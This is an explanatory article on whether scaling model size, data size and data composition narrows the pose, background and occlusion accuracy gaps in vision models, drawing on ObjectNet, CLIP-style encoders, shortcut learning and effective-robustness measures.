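# Does scale close the viewpoint, background and occlusion gaps in vision models?

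## What is being asked: factors, shortcuts and three kinds of scale

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs information about its contents, in the simplest case the name of the main object. For more than a decade the standard test has been ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and a separate test set. In 2015 a research team announced a model that beat human accuracy on the ImageNet test. Radford, Kim and colleagues recount in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that researchers have since repeatedly found that such models still make simple mistakes and score much lower on newly collected photographs. Many of the mistakes occur when the object is at an odd angle, in an unusual place or partly hidden. Models and their training sets have grown enormously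 since then, and scores on the harder photographs have risen. It is less clear how far this growth has reduced the mistakes caused by angle, setting and obstruction, and whether larger models have better ways of recognising objects or have just been trained on more images like the ones in the tests.

One photograph shows a chair upright on a kitchen floor. Another shows the same chair overturned on a lawn. A third shows it upright in the kitchen again, with a table hiding its lower half. A person names the chair in all three.

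The plain kitchen photograph mainly tests whether the model recognises chairs at all, because datasets contain many such pictures. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of 3D objects, notes that ImageNet and many other collections mostly show their subjects from the front, in a canonical orientation. The half-hidden chair tests whether the model can identify an object from part of its shape. The overturned chair on the lawn changes both orientation and background, so if the model misidentifies it, either could be the cause. Separating the two effects requires photographs of an overturned chair in the kitchen and an upright one on the lawn. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues applied this kind of control to real photographs in *ObjectNet* (2019), a test set with random rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. Its objects are largely centred and unobstructed, so occlusion needs a separate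 test.

A *factor* is a property that can vary while the object's class stays the same. The factors considered here are pose, background and occlusion (something blocking the view). The *gap* for a factor is accuracy under familiar conditions minus accuracy after the factor has changed, in percentage points. A model that names 90% of upright chairs and 70% of overturned ones has a pose gap of 20 points. *Distribution shift* is a broader term for any systematic difference between the images used to train a model and the images it is given later. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes natural shifts, which come from things like lighting or location, from synthetic ones, which researchers make by altering existing test images. For example, photographing a chair on a lawn gives a natural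 shift, while pasting a chair onto a picture of a lawn gives a synthetic one. Pasting changes little besides the background, but the result looks pasted.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, such as snow for "polar bear". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when corner no longer predicted shape, because it had learned position. The training data didn't rule this out, since shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label. Position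 counts as a shortcut only because people wanted the network to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution depends on the observer.

A kitchen background can be a shortcut for recognising chairs, just as the corner was for stars. Adding more kitchen photographs will never show whether a model recognises the chair or relies on the kitchen, but testing it on a chair on a lawn might. Even so, a drop in accuracy on the lawn does not prove that the model used a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls shortcuts a "potential" source of such drops. A model that doesn't rely on kitchens at all may still fail on an overturned chair because its training images rarely showed the underside of a seat.

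In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) make a related distinction inside the network. They trained the same architectures on clean images and on images with a planted cue, such as a handwritten digit in the corner that matched the class. They then split the extra error on clean test images into a part due to the network learning the cue and a part due to it losing features that would have worked without the cue. For example, a model can misclassify ships because it relies on the digit, and also because it retained less about ships when the digit was available in training.

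### How CLIP-style models learn, and how researchers test them

Older ImageNet models learn from images that people have sorted into classes, whereas CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from captions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and used them to train two networks together: a *vision encoder*, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

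Each training batch contains 32,768 true pairs of an image and its caption. Training computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption in the batch, about a billion combinations. A softmax turns each image's similarities into probabilities over the captions, and the loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the probability of its true caption. The same calculation gives a loss for each caption over all the images, and the total loss is the average of the image and caption losses. Reducing this loss pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. Other groups have since trained many models the same way, and the term "CLIP-style" covers them all.

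This objective does not distinguish an object from its surroundings. If a caption reads "grandpa's chair on the lawn", the grass in the picture is as useful as the chair for picking that caption out of the batch.

*Zero-shot classification* means classifying a photograph with no further training. A researcher writes a description for each candidate class ("A photo of a chair.", "A photo of a stool."), runs the descriptions through the text encoder and the photograph through the vision encoder, and picks the class whose encoded description is closest to the encoded photograph. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by using a sentence like these instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 phrasings. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training images.

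A *linear probe* doesn't use the text encoder. The researcher freezes the vision encoder, passes labelled images through it, and fits a linear classifier (roughly, one weighted sum per class) to the output vectors. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to retraining the whole network because retraining can hide what the encoder failed to learn earlier by correcting it. But a probe also learns from labelled images, and it can pick up their shortcuts. When they fitted one on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy across seven shifted test sets fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came mainly from spurious correlations but had no confident answer. Zero-shot and probe scores for the same encoder therefore measure different things, and a trend in one may not appear in the other.

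### Model size, data size, data composition

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in the model (*model size*), the number of training images (*data size*) or, less obviously, what those images contain (*data composition*). Composition is included because a much larger collection usually differs in content as well as size. For example, CLIP's team collected its 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that matched 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query, rather than by sampling the web at random.

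Most headline comparisons change all of these at once. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, an older network with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP was larger, used about 300 times as many training images, drew them from different sources, learned from captions instead of labels, and was not trained on ImageNet. They said their results did not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues later tested five candidate causes and attributed nearly all of CLIP's advantage under natural shift to the make-up of its training images.

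Other experiments vary one quantity at a time. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports results for three model sizes, each trained separately on three dataset sizes. The zero-shot ImageNet accuracies below all come from training runs that processed 100 billion examples, so runs on the smaller datasets repeated the same data many times.

| Model size | 1 billion examples in collection | 10 billion | 100 billion |
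|---|---|---|---|
| B (smallest) | 58.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| L | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| H (largest) | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |

On the largest collection, going from B to H adds 14.1 points of ImageNet accuracy. Giving H a hundred times more data adds 4.7 points, nearly all of it from the first tenfold increase. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much extra data helps on other tests. On a geolocation task with DollarStreet, a set of household photographs from around the world, the same hundredfold increase takes H from 35.4% to 46.3%, and half of that gain comes from the last tenfold increase.

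The effect of longer training can also be mistaken for the effect of more data. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) found that increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs either didn't help their smaller models or made them worse, unless they also extended training to 34 billion examples.

Cherti and colleagues also give some of the clearest evidence on the composition of training data. They trained the architectures that OpenAI had used on LAION, an open collection of web images and captions, and fitted error as a power of training compute. On a group of shifted versions of ImageNet, the exponent was −0.24 for OpenAI's models and −0.13 for those trained on LAION, so ten times the compute cuts errors by about 42% with OpenAI's data and about 26% with LAION. The exact slopes are not very reliable,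 because OpenAI's line is fitted to only three models. On retrieval, where the model must find the image that matches a caption, the LAION models improved faster, so neither collection is better for both tasks. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) later held data size fixed by comparing three open collections of 1.4 billion pairs each, and found that one of them, DFN, consistently gave the best results.

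Researchers disagree about whether model size improves robustness when the training data are fixed. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) cites tests of several hundred models in which changes to architecture and training-set size mostly didn't affect *effective robustness* (accuracy on a shifted test beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts), while new pretraining data could raise it. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also describes the data as essential, but reports substantial effects from architecture, model size, image resolution and the list of candidate classes.

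### What "closing the gap" can mean

Suppose that scale, of whichever sort, has turned model A into model B. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy on changed images | 40% | 65% |
| Gap | 40 points | 30 points |
| Relative loss (gap ÷ familiar accuracy) | 50% | about 32% |
| Error ratio (error on changed images ÷ error on familiar images) | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 | 35 ÷ 5 = 7 |

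B is less sensitive to the change than A when measured by the gap or the relative loss, but more than twice as sensitive when measured by the error ratio. The ratio is higher for B because its error rate is 42% lower than A's on changed images (35 in a hundred, down from 60) but 75% lower on familiar images (5, down from 20). In a set with equal numbers of familiar and changed images, the changed ones account for 75% of A's mistakes and 87.5% of B's.

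Someone choosing a model for a robot needs only the 65%, while someone asking which failures are left needs the error ratio. (With photographs labelled by factor, the usual denominator is the overall error rate instead of the error on familiar images.) Both the gap and the ratio can mislead. A model that scores 10% on familiar images and 5% on the others has a gap of only 5 points, even though it fails on nearly all of them. And if B improved from 95% to 99% on familiar images with no change on the others, its error ratio would rise from 7 to 35, although it had not got worse at anything. Published work mixes the two measures. Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes under natural shift as on ImageNet, which is a ratio, and soon afterwards that CLIP shrinks the gap by up to 75%, which refers to a difference. Those two figures cannot be compared without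 the underlying accuracies.

People who say that scale closes the gap may mean that it raises accuracy under changed conditions (the accuracy claim) or that it removes reliance on shortcuts (the shortcut claim). The accuracy claim holds for Model B, since 65 is more than 40, but the model's scores are not evidence for or against the shortcut claim.

The accuracy claim can hold while the shortcut claim fails. A web-scale dataset contains many images of garden furniture, so a model may recognize a chair on a lawn because it has learned to associate lawns with chairs too. It could still fail on a chair on a frozen lake. Radford and colleagues note in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the test. There is evidence against the crudest version of this worry. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*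 (2024) reports earlier work in which CLIP stayed strongly robust after researchers pruned the training images most similar to the test sets. But this pruning leaves broader correlations in place, such as cows appearing mostly on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020, before CLIP, that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

Accuracy alone can't test the shortcut claim because, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out, it doesn't separate background reliance from confusion between similar classes. A model that calls the garden chair a stool has confused similar classes, while one that calls it a lawnmower may be relying on the background. A more direct method is to pair objects with conflicting cues and measure *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the model handles worst. UrbanCars, a set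 of composite images, does this with two cues, the background and a nearby object. It places city cars and country cars against city or country backgrounds, beside a city or country object such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public CLIP-style models on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model scored higher on ImageNet 25 times, with an average gain of 2.6 points across all 26. However, its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. Across all 194 models, model size correlated with accuracy when both cues agreed with the car (a rank correlation of 0.52), but hardly at all when both conflicted with it (0.16). Data size correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and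 0.54).

The fall of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and dropped in 13, and it varied erratically within model families. Three successively larger models trained on the same 2.5 billion pairs scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. Across the comparisons, which include no model with more than 3.6 billion parameters, the larger model almost always scored higher on ImageNet but did worse about half the time on the cars whose surroundings misled it most.

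## ObjectNet: how much of the accuracy drop has been recovered

ObjectNet is useful for checking the accuracy claim because researchers have tested models from 2012 through 2025 on the same photographs. To build it, Barbu and colleagues paid 5,982 online workers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object from a short list of names, then followed phone instructions that specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and one of three camera positions (above, to the side or at 45 degrees). The phone showed the rotation as a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker aligned the chair with the box. Workers never saw an example photograph, since that might have steered them towards one kind of chair.

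Software picked the room, rotation and camera position at random. This breaks up associations usually found in web photographs, so a frying pan should appear in bedrooms about as often as in kitchens. Pose still correlates with class to some extent, because workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees and some objects are hard to balance upside down.

Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. About 23% of the submissions were pictures of a screen, from workers who did not have the object. The final set has 313 classes with roughly 160 photographs each, and 113 of the classes also appear in ImageNet. All the objects are household things that are safe to pick up, so there are no cars, beds or animals. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the photographs. Each photograph has a red border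 one pixel wide, so that anyone can check training collections for leaked copies.

### The drop in 2019

Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. All six scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer models did better on both sets, but the gap hardly changed. ResNet-152, a 2016 model, named 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly.

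The ObjectNet paper also splits ResNet-152's accuracy by control and reports a difference between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The method inflates these figures. For each class, it ranks the rooms used as backgrounds by accuracy, then averages the best rooms and the worst rooms across classes. With 160 photographs in a class, each room has about 40. If the model had the same 29% chance of success in every room, luck alone would typically separate its best and worst rooms by 13 to 15 points. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. The paper adds that keeping only the best settings brings accuracy most of the way back to ImageNet levels, but this result is also inflated because the settings were chosen after seeing the scores. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about any one factor, although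 the total drop is well supported.

They also tested whether the drop came mainly from unfamiliarity with the new photographs. Making a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of it. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64, which is about half the dataset. They compare this with eleven other datasets, where eight images per class had added about 37 points on average. The comparison is uneven, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the shared classes in ImageNet and so had less to gain from the first few examples. Still, if unfamiliar cameras and lighting had been the main cause of the drop, 64 examples per class should have raised accuracy above 50%.

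### Clutter as a cause

The 2019 controls did not include clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the models had to name one object in scenes that often held several, whereas ImageNet photographs tend to show a single object close up. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and tested six models on both the boxed areas and the whole photographs. Cropping to the box raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, accuracy rose from about 27% to 70%.

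However, Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and he couldn't find out why because the original code was not yet available. His crops recovered only 10 to 15 points of the drop when compared with the published scores. As a best case, he added 30 points to the published results, which still left a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet. A revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced a family of pretrained models, used the same boxes and also reports a solid improvement from cropping.

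Clutter probably explains part of the drop, but cropping also removes most of the room, which was one of the factors under test, and makes the object larger in the model's input. Borji compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too.

While drawing the boxes, he noticed other sources of error. Some photographs had the wrong label. Hands often covered part of the object, although Barbu and colleagues describe occlusion as rare and light. Some classes are hard to tell apart in any pose, such as a bath towel and a dishrag, or a padlock and a combination lock. These problems all lower the score but have little to do with rotation, viewpoint or room.

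### From CLIP to the encoders of 2025

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists zero-shot scores for two versions of CLIP, which was released in 2021. The smaller one (B/16) scores 68.3% on ImageNet and 55.3% on ObjectNet, and the larger one (L/14) scores 75.5% and 69.9%. The larger version's drop of 5.6 points can't be read as a near-complete recovery from the earlier 40 to 45, because the two drops come from tests that are too different to compare.

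Linear probes are closer to the 2019 set-up, because the classifier again learns from ImageNet's labelled photographs. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on ImageNet for each of several frozen vision encoders, then tested it on ObjectNet. Some encoders had learned from captioned images, as CLIP did. Others were *self-supervised*, meaning they had learned from images alone, for example by matching the output for a small crop to the output for the whole picture. The gap and the error ratio (ObjectNet error divided by ImageNet error) below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

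| Encoder | Parameters | Learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 billion | captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.1 billion | captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 17.5 billion | captions | 87.9% | 71.9% | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | images alone | 85.9% | 69.7% | 16.2 | 2.1 |
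| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | images alone | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| Franca | 1.1 billion | images alone | 84.8% | 54.5% | 30.3 | 3.0 |
| ViT-22B (different protocol) | 22 billion | labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | 15.2 | 2.4 |

In the best row, the gap has shrunk from 40–45 points to about 9, so roughly four fifths of the original drop has been recovered. This figure is approximate because the 2019 gap compared the same 113 classes in both datasets, while the ImageNet column here covers all 1,000. Barbu and colleagues found the shared classes slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so a like-for-like gap today might be a little smaller. The Perception Encoder still gets one in five ObjectNet photographs wrong, compared with about one in nine on ImageNet.

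DINOv3 scores 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet and 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. Its gain on ObjectNet's unusual photographs is far larger than would be expected from its ImageNet accuracy, and effective robustness measures this kind of gain.

The models' ObjectNet scores don't follow parameter count either. ViT-22B, which learned from a private collection of billions of labelled images, is the largest model here and has the highest ImageNet score, but its ObjectNet score is about six points below the Perception Encoder's. This comparison is loose because ViT-22B's figures come from an earlier paper with a slightly different protocol. EVA-CLIP, which was tested under conditions matching the Perception Encoder's, has about nine times as many parameters and scores 8.3 points lower. Web-DINO and DINOv3 are the same size and both learned without captions, but their scores differ by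 9.3 points. Web-DINO was scaled up on uncurated images, whereas DINOv3 learned from carefully selected images and some ImageNet photographs. The two also differ in training method, so curation may account for only some of the gap.

DINOv3's score is also evidence that an encoder does not need captions to do well on ObjectNet. DINOv3 comes within 1.2 points of the Perception Encoder and is much better at matching points on an object across views.

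### Why zero-shot scores belong on a separate line

The highest published accuracies on ObjectNet come from zero-shot classification. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.2% for its largest model, the best result in its April 2025 comparison. SigLIP 2 reaches 88.0%, and LiT-22B, which pairs the 22-billion-parameter ViT with a text encoder, reaches 87.6%. The table lists these scores with the probe results for the same encoders.

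| Encoder | Test | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4% | 88.2% | −2.8 |
| | linear probe | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 |
| | linear probe | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| ViT-22B | zero-shot, as LiT-22B | 85.9% | 87.6% | −1.7 |
| | linear probe, different protocol | 89.5% | 74.3% | 15.2 |

In the zero-shot figures, accuracy is higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this does not mean that these encoders recognize an overturned chair in a washroom more easily than an upright one in a kitchen.

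The number of possible answers is a large part of the explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, while the standard version of ObjectNet uses only the 113 classes the two datasets share, so there are far fewer wrong answers. When Bolya and colleagues tested on all 313 ObjectNet classes, the Perception Encoder's accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 79.0% and SigLIP 2's from 88.0% to 78.1%. Those drops come partly from the longer list and partly from the 200 extra classes, which may be harder in themselves. The score of a probe trained on ImageNet also depends on whether the evaluator uses all 1,000 of its outputs or only those that match ObjectNet classes.

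Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the class descriptions, and a probe can learn shortcuts from the ImageNet photographs used to fit it. Such shortcuts could explain why, in the table, the probes beat the zero-shot classifiers by about four points on ImageNet but trail them by eight or more on ObjectNet. But the difference in candidate lists could also produce much of this pattern, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

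Image resolution also affects accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues tested the B/16 version of SigLIP 2 at several resolutions, and going from 224 to 512 pixels a side added 3.0 points on ImageNet and 4.2 on ObjectNet. Resolution does not explain the low probe score for the largest SigLIP 2, because the probe used a higher resolution (512 pixels) than the zero-shot test (384).

A chart from ResNet-152's 29% in 2019 to 88.2% in 2025 would therefore reflect both six years of progress and a change of test, so it is safer to compare results from the same evaluation method.

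### Size, data and training method

The SigLIP 2 family allows a fairly clean comparison of model sizes because Tschannen and colleagues trained every size on 40 billion examples from the same web collection. These are the zero-shot scores at 256 pixels.

| Vision encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 86 million | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 82.5% | 83.0% |
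| So400m/16 | 400 million | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| g/16 | 1 billion | 84.5% | 87.1% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 5.4 points on ImageNet and 12.6 on ObjectNet. The error rate falls by about a quarter on ImageNet and by half on ObjectNet. The smallest model also had an extra round of training guided by a larger one, so the table probably understates the effect of size. These gains are consistent with the poor results of EVA-CLIP and ViT-22B in the probe table if size helps a good deal within one training recipe but differences between recipes can outweigh that benefit.

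The choice of training data can change ImageNet and ObjectNet scores by different amounts. DFN and MetaCLIP are CLIP-style models trained on image-text pairs that their developers selected in different ways. DFN's developers used a filtering network trained on ImageNet and two other image sets. At the L/14 size, DFN leads MetaCLIP by 3.0 points on ImageNet but only 0.2 on ObjectNet, as one might expect if the filter favours ImageNet-like pictures. However, at the smaller B/16 size it leads by 3.8 points on ImageNet and 3.2 on ObjectNet, so the pattern is not consistent.

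Bolya and colleagues offer better evidence on training method because they changed the recipe step by step while holding the data fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs and training compute roughly constant. In one step, they heavily cropped the training images at random, mirrored them, and varied their brightness and colour saturation. This added 2.4 points on ObjectNet but only 0.7 on average over the six test sets they tracked. They also compared the finished recipe with the original CLIP recipe at three model sizes. ObjectNet accuracy rose distinctly faster with size under the new recipe, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how it is trained.

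In their last step, they trained the encoder on 22 million captioned videos. ObjectNet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2%, and ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 85.4%. The gain on ObjectNet could come from the video frames, which often show an object from several sides, or from the new captions, which a language model wrote. In a smaller trial, training with only the videos' original titles and descriptions raised ObjectNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and adding new captions increased the gain to 1.7. The new captions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the trial doesn't separate the effect of changing viewpoint from the effects of everything else in the videos.

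### What people can do

Barbu and colleagues reported a human score of about 95%, from a pilot with seven annotators. The annotators said which objects were present in a scene, and Borji noted that this is a different task from recognising an isolated object out of context.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, ran a much larger study. They took 2,500 photographs from each of ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 shared classes chosen to be unlike one another, and cropped each photograph to the object. Each photograph appeared on screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image immediately followed to interrupt further visual processing, and the viewer then picked one of 50 class names with no time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, which gave about 200,000 usable answers. The *minimum viewing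 time* of a photograph is the shortest duration at which at least half of its viewers named it correctly.

In a laboratory repeat with 12 people and 200 of the photographs, viewers who had 10 seconds were right nearly 100% of the time. The online score was about 10 points lower, which Mayo and colleagues attribute to distraction. People were about equally accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet, and the spread of viewing times was very similar. By this measure, ObjectNet's crops are no harder for people than ImageNet's, so the extra difficulty is mostly specific to models.

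Models did worse on photographs that people took longer to recognise, and the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was widest on those photographs. In most model families, larger models narrowed the gap on photographs that people recognised quickly but made little progress on the harder ones. CLIP models improved on both, although the largest seemed to be losing some of that advantage. The harder photographs are rare in both datasets, so a model can raise its overall score substantially without getting much better at them. These results predate the Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, which may show a different pattern.

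The size of the remaining gap between models and people depends on which scores are compared. The Perception Encoder's zero-shot score of 88.2% is about 7 points below the pilot's 95%, and its probe score of 80.2% is almost 20 points below the laboratory result. Neither comparison is fair. The people in the laboratory saw cropped objects and chose among 50 dissimilar names, while the encoder received whole scenes and had at least 113 candidates. A fair test would give the encoder the same crops and the same 50 names. Mislabelled photographs probably account for only a little of the gap. Mayo and colleagues discarded 229 of their 5,000 photographs, or 4.6%, and that count includes bad crops and photographs that someone had seen twice.

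### One total for several factors

Models have recovered most of the accuracy drop, but the overall score doesn't show which factor they now handle better. In a hypothetical test set, half the images show objects in an unusual pose and, independently, half show them in an unusual room. An old model loses 20 points for each factor. If one new model eliminates the loss from pose and another eliminates the loss from rooms, both get the same overall score.

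| Photographs (a quarter of the set each) | Old model | Copes with pose | Copes with rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pose, usual room | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unusual pose, usual room | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Usual pose, unusual room | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Unusual pose, unusual room | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Whole set | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The bottom row shows the same ten-point gain for both new models, but a robot that picks up fallen objects in a familiar kitchen would do much better with the first.

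ObjectNet's records could separate the two cases, because they give the requested room, rotation and viewpoint for every photograph. Comparing upright and upside-down objects across all classes, for example, would also avoid the ranking problem in the 2019 breakdown. But Tschannen, Bolya and Siméoni and their colleagues all report a single ObjectNet accuracy figure for each set of classes. ObjectNet has no such records for clutter, dim light or hands covering the object. The 2.4 points that Bolya and colleagues gained by altering their training images could have come from any of several sources. Random cropping might help with objects partly covered by a hand, and brightness changes might help with badly lit rooms, without the encoder getting any better at recognising a chair on its side.

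## Effective robustness: gains beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

DINOv3 and DINOv2 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so DINOv3's lead on ObjectNet is unlikely to come from better general recognition. Most pairs of models differ on both tests, so comparing them requires estimating the ObjectNet accuracy that models with a given ImageNet accuracy normally reach.

### The accuracy line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made this estimate from 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on an ordinary one. After they rescaled both axes, the 78 models with standard ImageNet training fell close to a straight line. The line accounts for 95% of the variation between models on ObjectNet, and nearly all of it on ImageNetV2, a test set built by repeating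 ImageNet's original collection procedure. For the ObjectNet plot, they measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes that the two datasets share, which makes the two scores comparable.

The rescaling uses the *logit*. For an accuracy p, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2 and 99% has a logit of 4.6. The scale stretches out near 0% and 100%, where a model cannot gain or lose many more points. The line has the form

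logit(shifted accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where w and b come from fitting the standard models. *Effective robustness* is a model's actual shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts.

Suppose w is 0.9 and b is −1.0 (invented numbers). A model with 76% ordinary accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 1.0 leaves 0.04, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 51%. If the model actually scores 70% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is about 19 points.

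| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Gap (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 51% | 51% | 25 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 73% | 73% | 17 | 0 |
| C | 76% | 51% | 70% | 6 | 19 |

B has a smaller gap than A but no effective robustness, because on this line the gap shrinks anyway as ordinary accuracy rises. B also gets more of the changed photographs right than C does.

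A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. If A guessed at random on half the photographs, almost all of those guesses would be wrong, and its ordinary accuracy would fall to about 38% and its shifted accuracy to about 25%. The line predicts only 19% shifted accuracy for a model at 38%, so the damaged model would have about 6 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. The two measures can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, for example, trains a model on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, models trained this way averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

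### Why the points line up

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and rendered household objects, using more than 3,000 trained models. It used the probit, a transform that closely resembles the logit. The paper also found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the model's size, the length of training or the share of the training images used (from 1% to 80%) moved models along the line but not off it. A larger model did better on the shifted test by about as much as its ordinary accuracy predicted.

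They offer a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each image is a list of d numbers. Images of class y scatter around the point yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Here m is the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and change the spread to γσ. The new distance is

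m′ = (α/γ) m + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed weight vector θ, so the last term is close to zero. Since m is the probit of the accuracy, every classifier lies near the same line, with slope α/γ.

The argument fails if θ is not independent of Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that extra pretraining data could carry information about the shift, and a model trained on such data could sit above the line. For example, web photographs might include overturned chairs that ImageNet lacks. Real images are much more complicated than this two-class case, but the case gives one reason the content of the training data could matter in a way that the number of images does not.

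Under some shifts, ordinary and shifted accuracy do not follow a line. In one medical dataset, models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not included in training. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. They report that shortcuts can have this effect too. Researchers therefore have to check that a line exists for each pair of tests before they use it to measure effective robustness.

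### What lifts a model above the line

Of the interventions Taori and colleagues examined, only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained on an additional 300 million images, which reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

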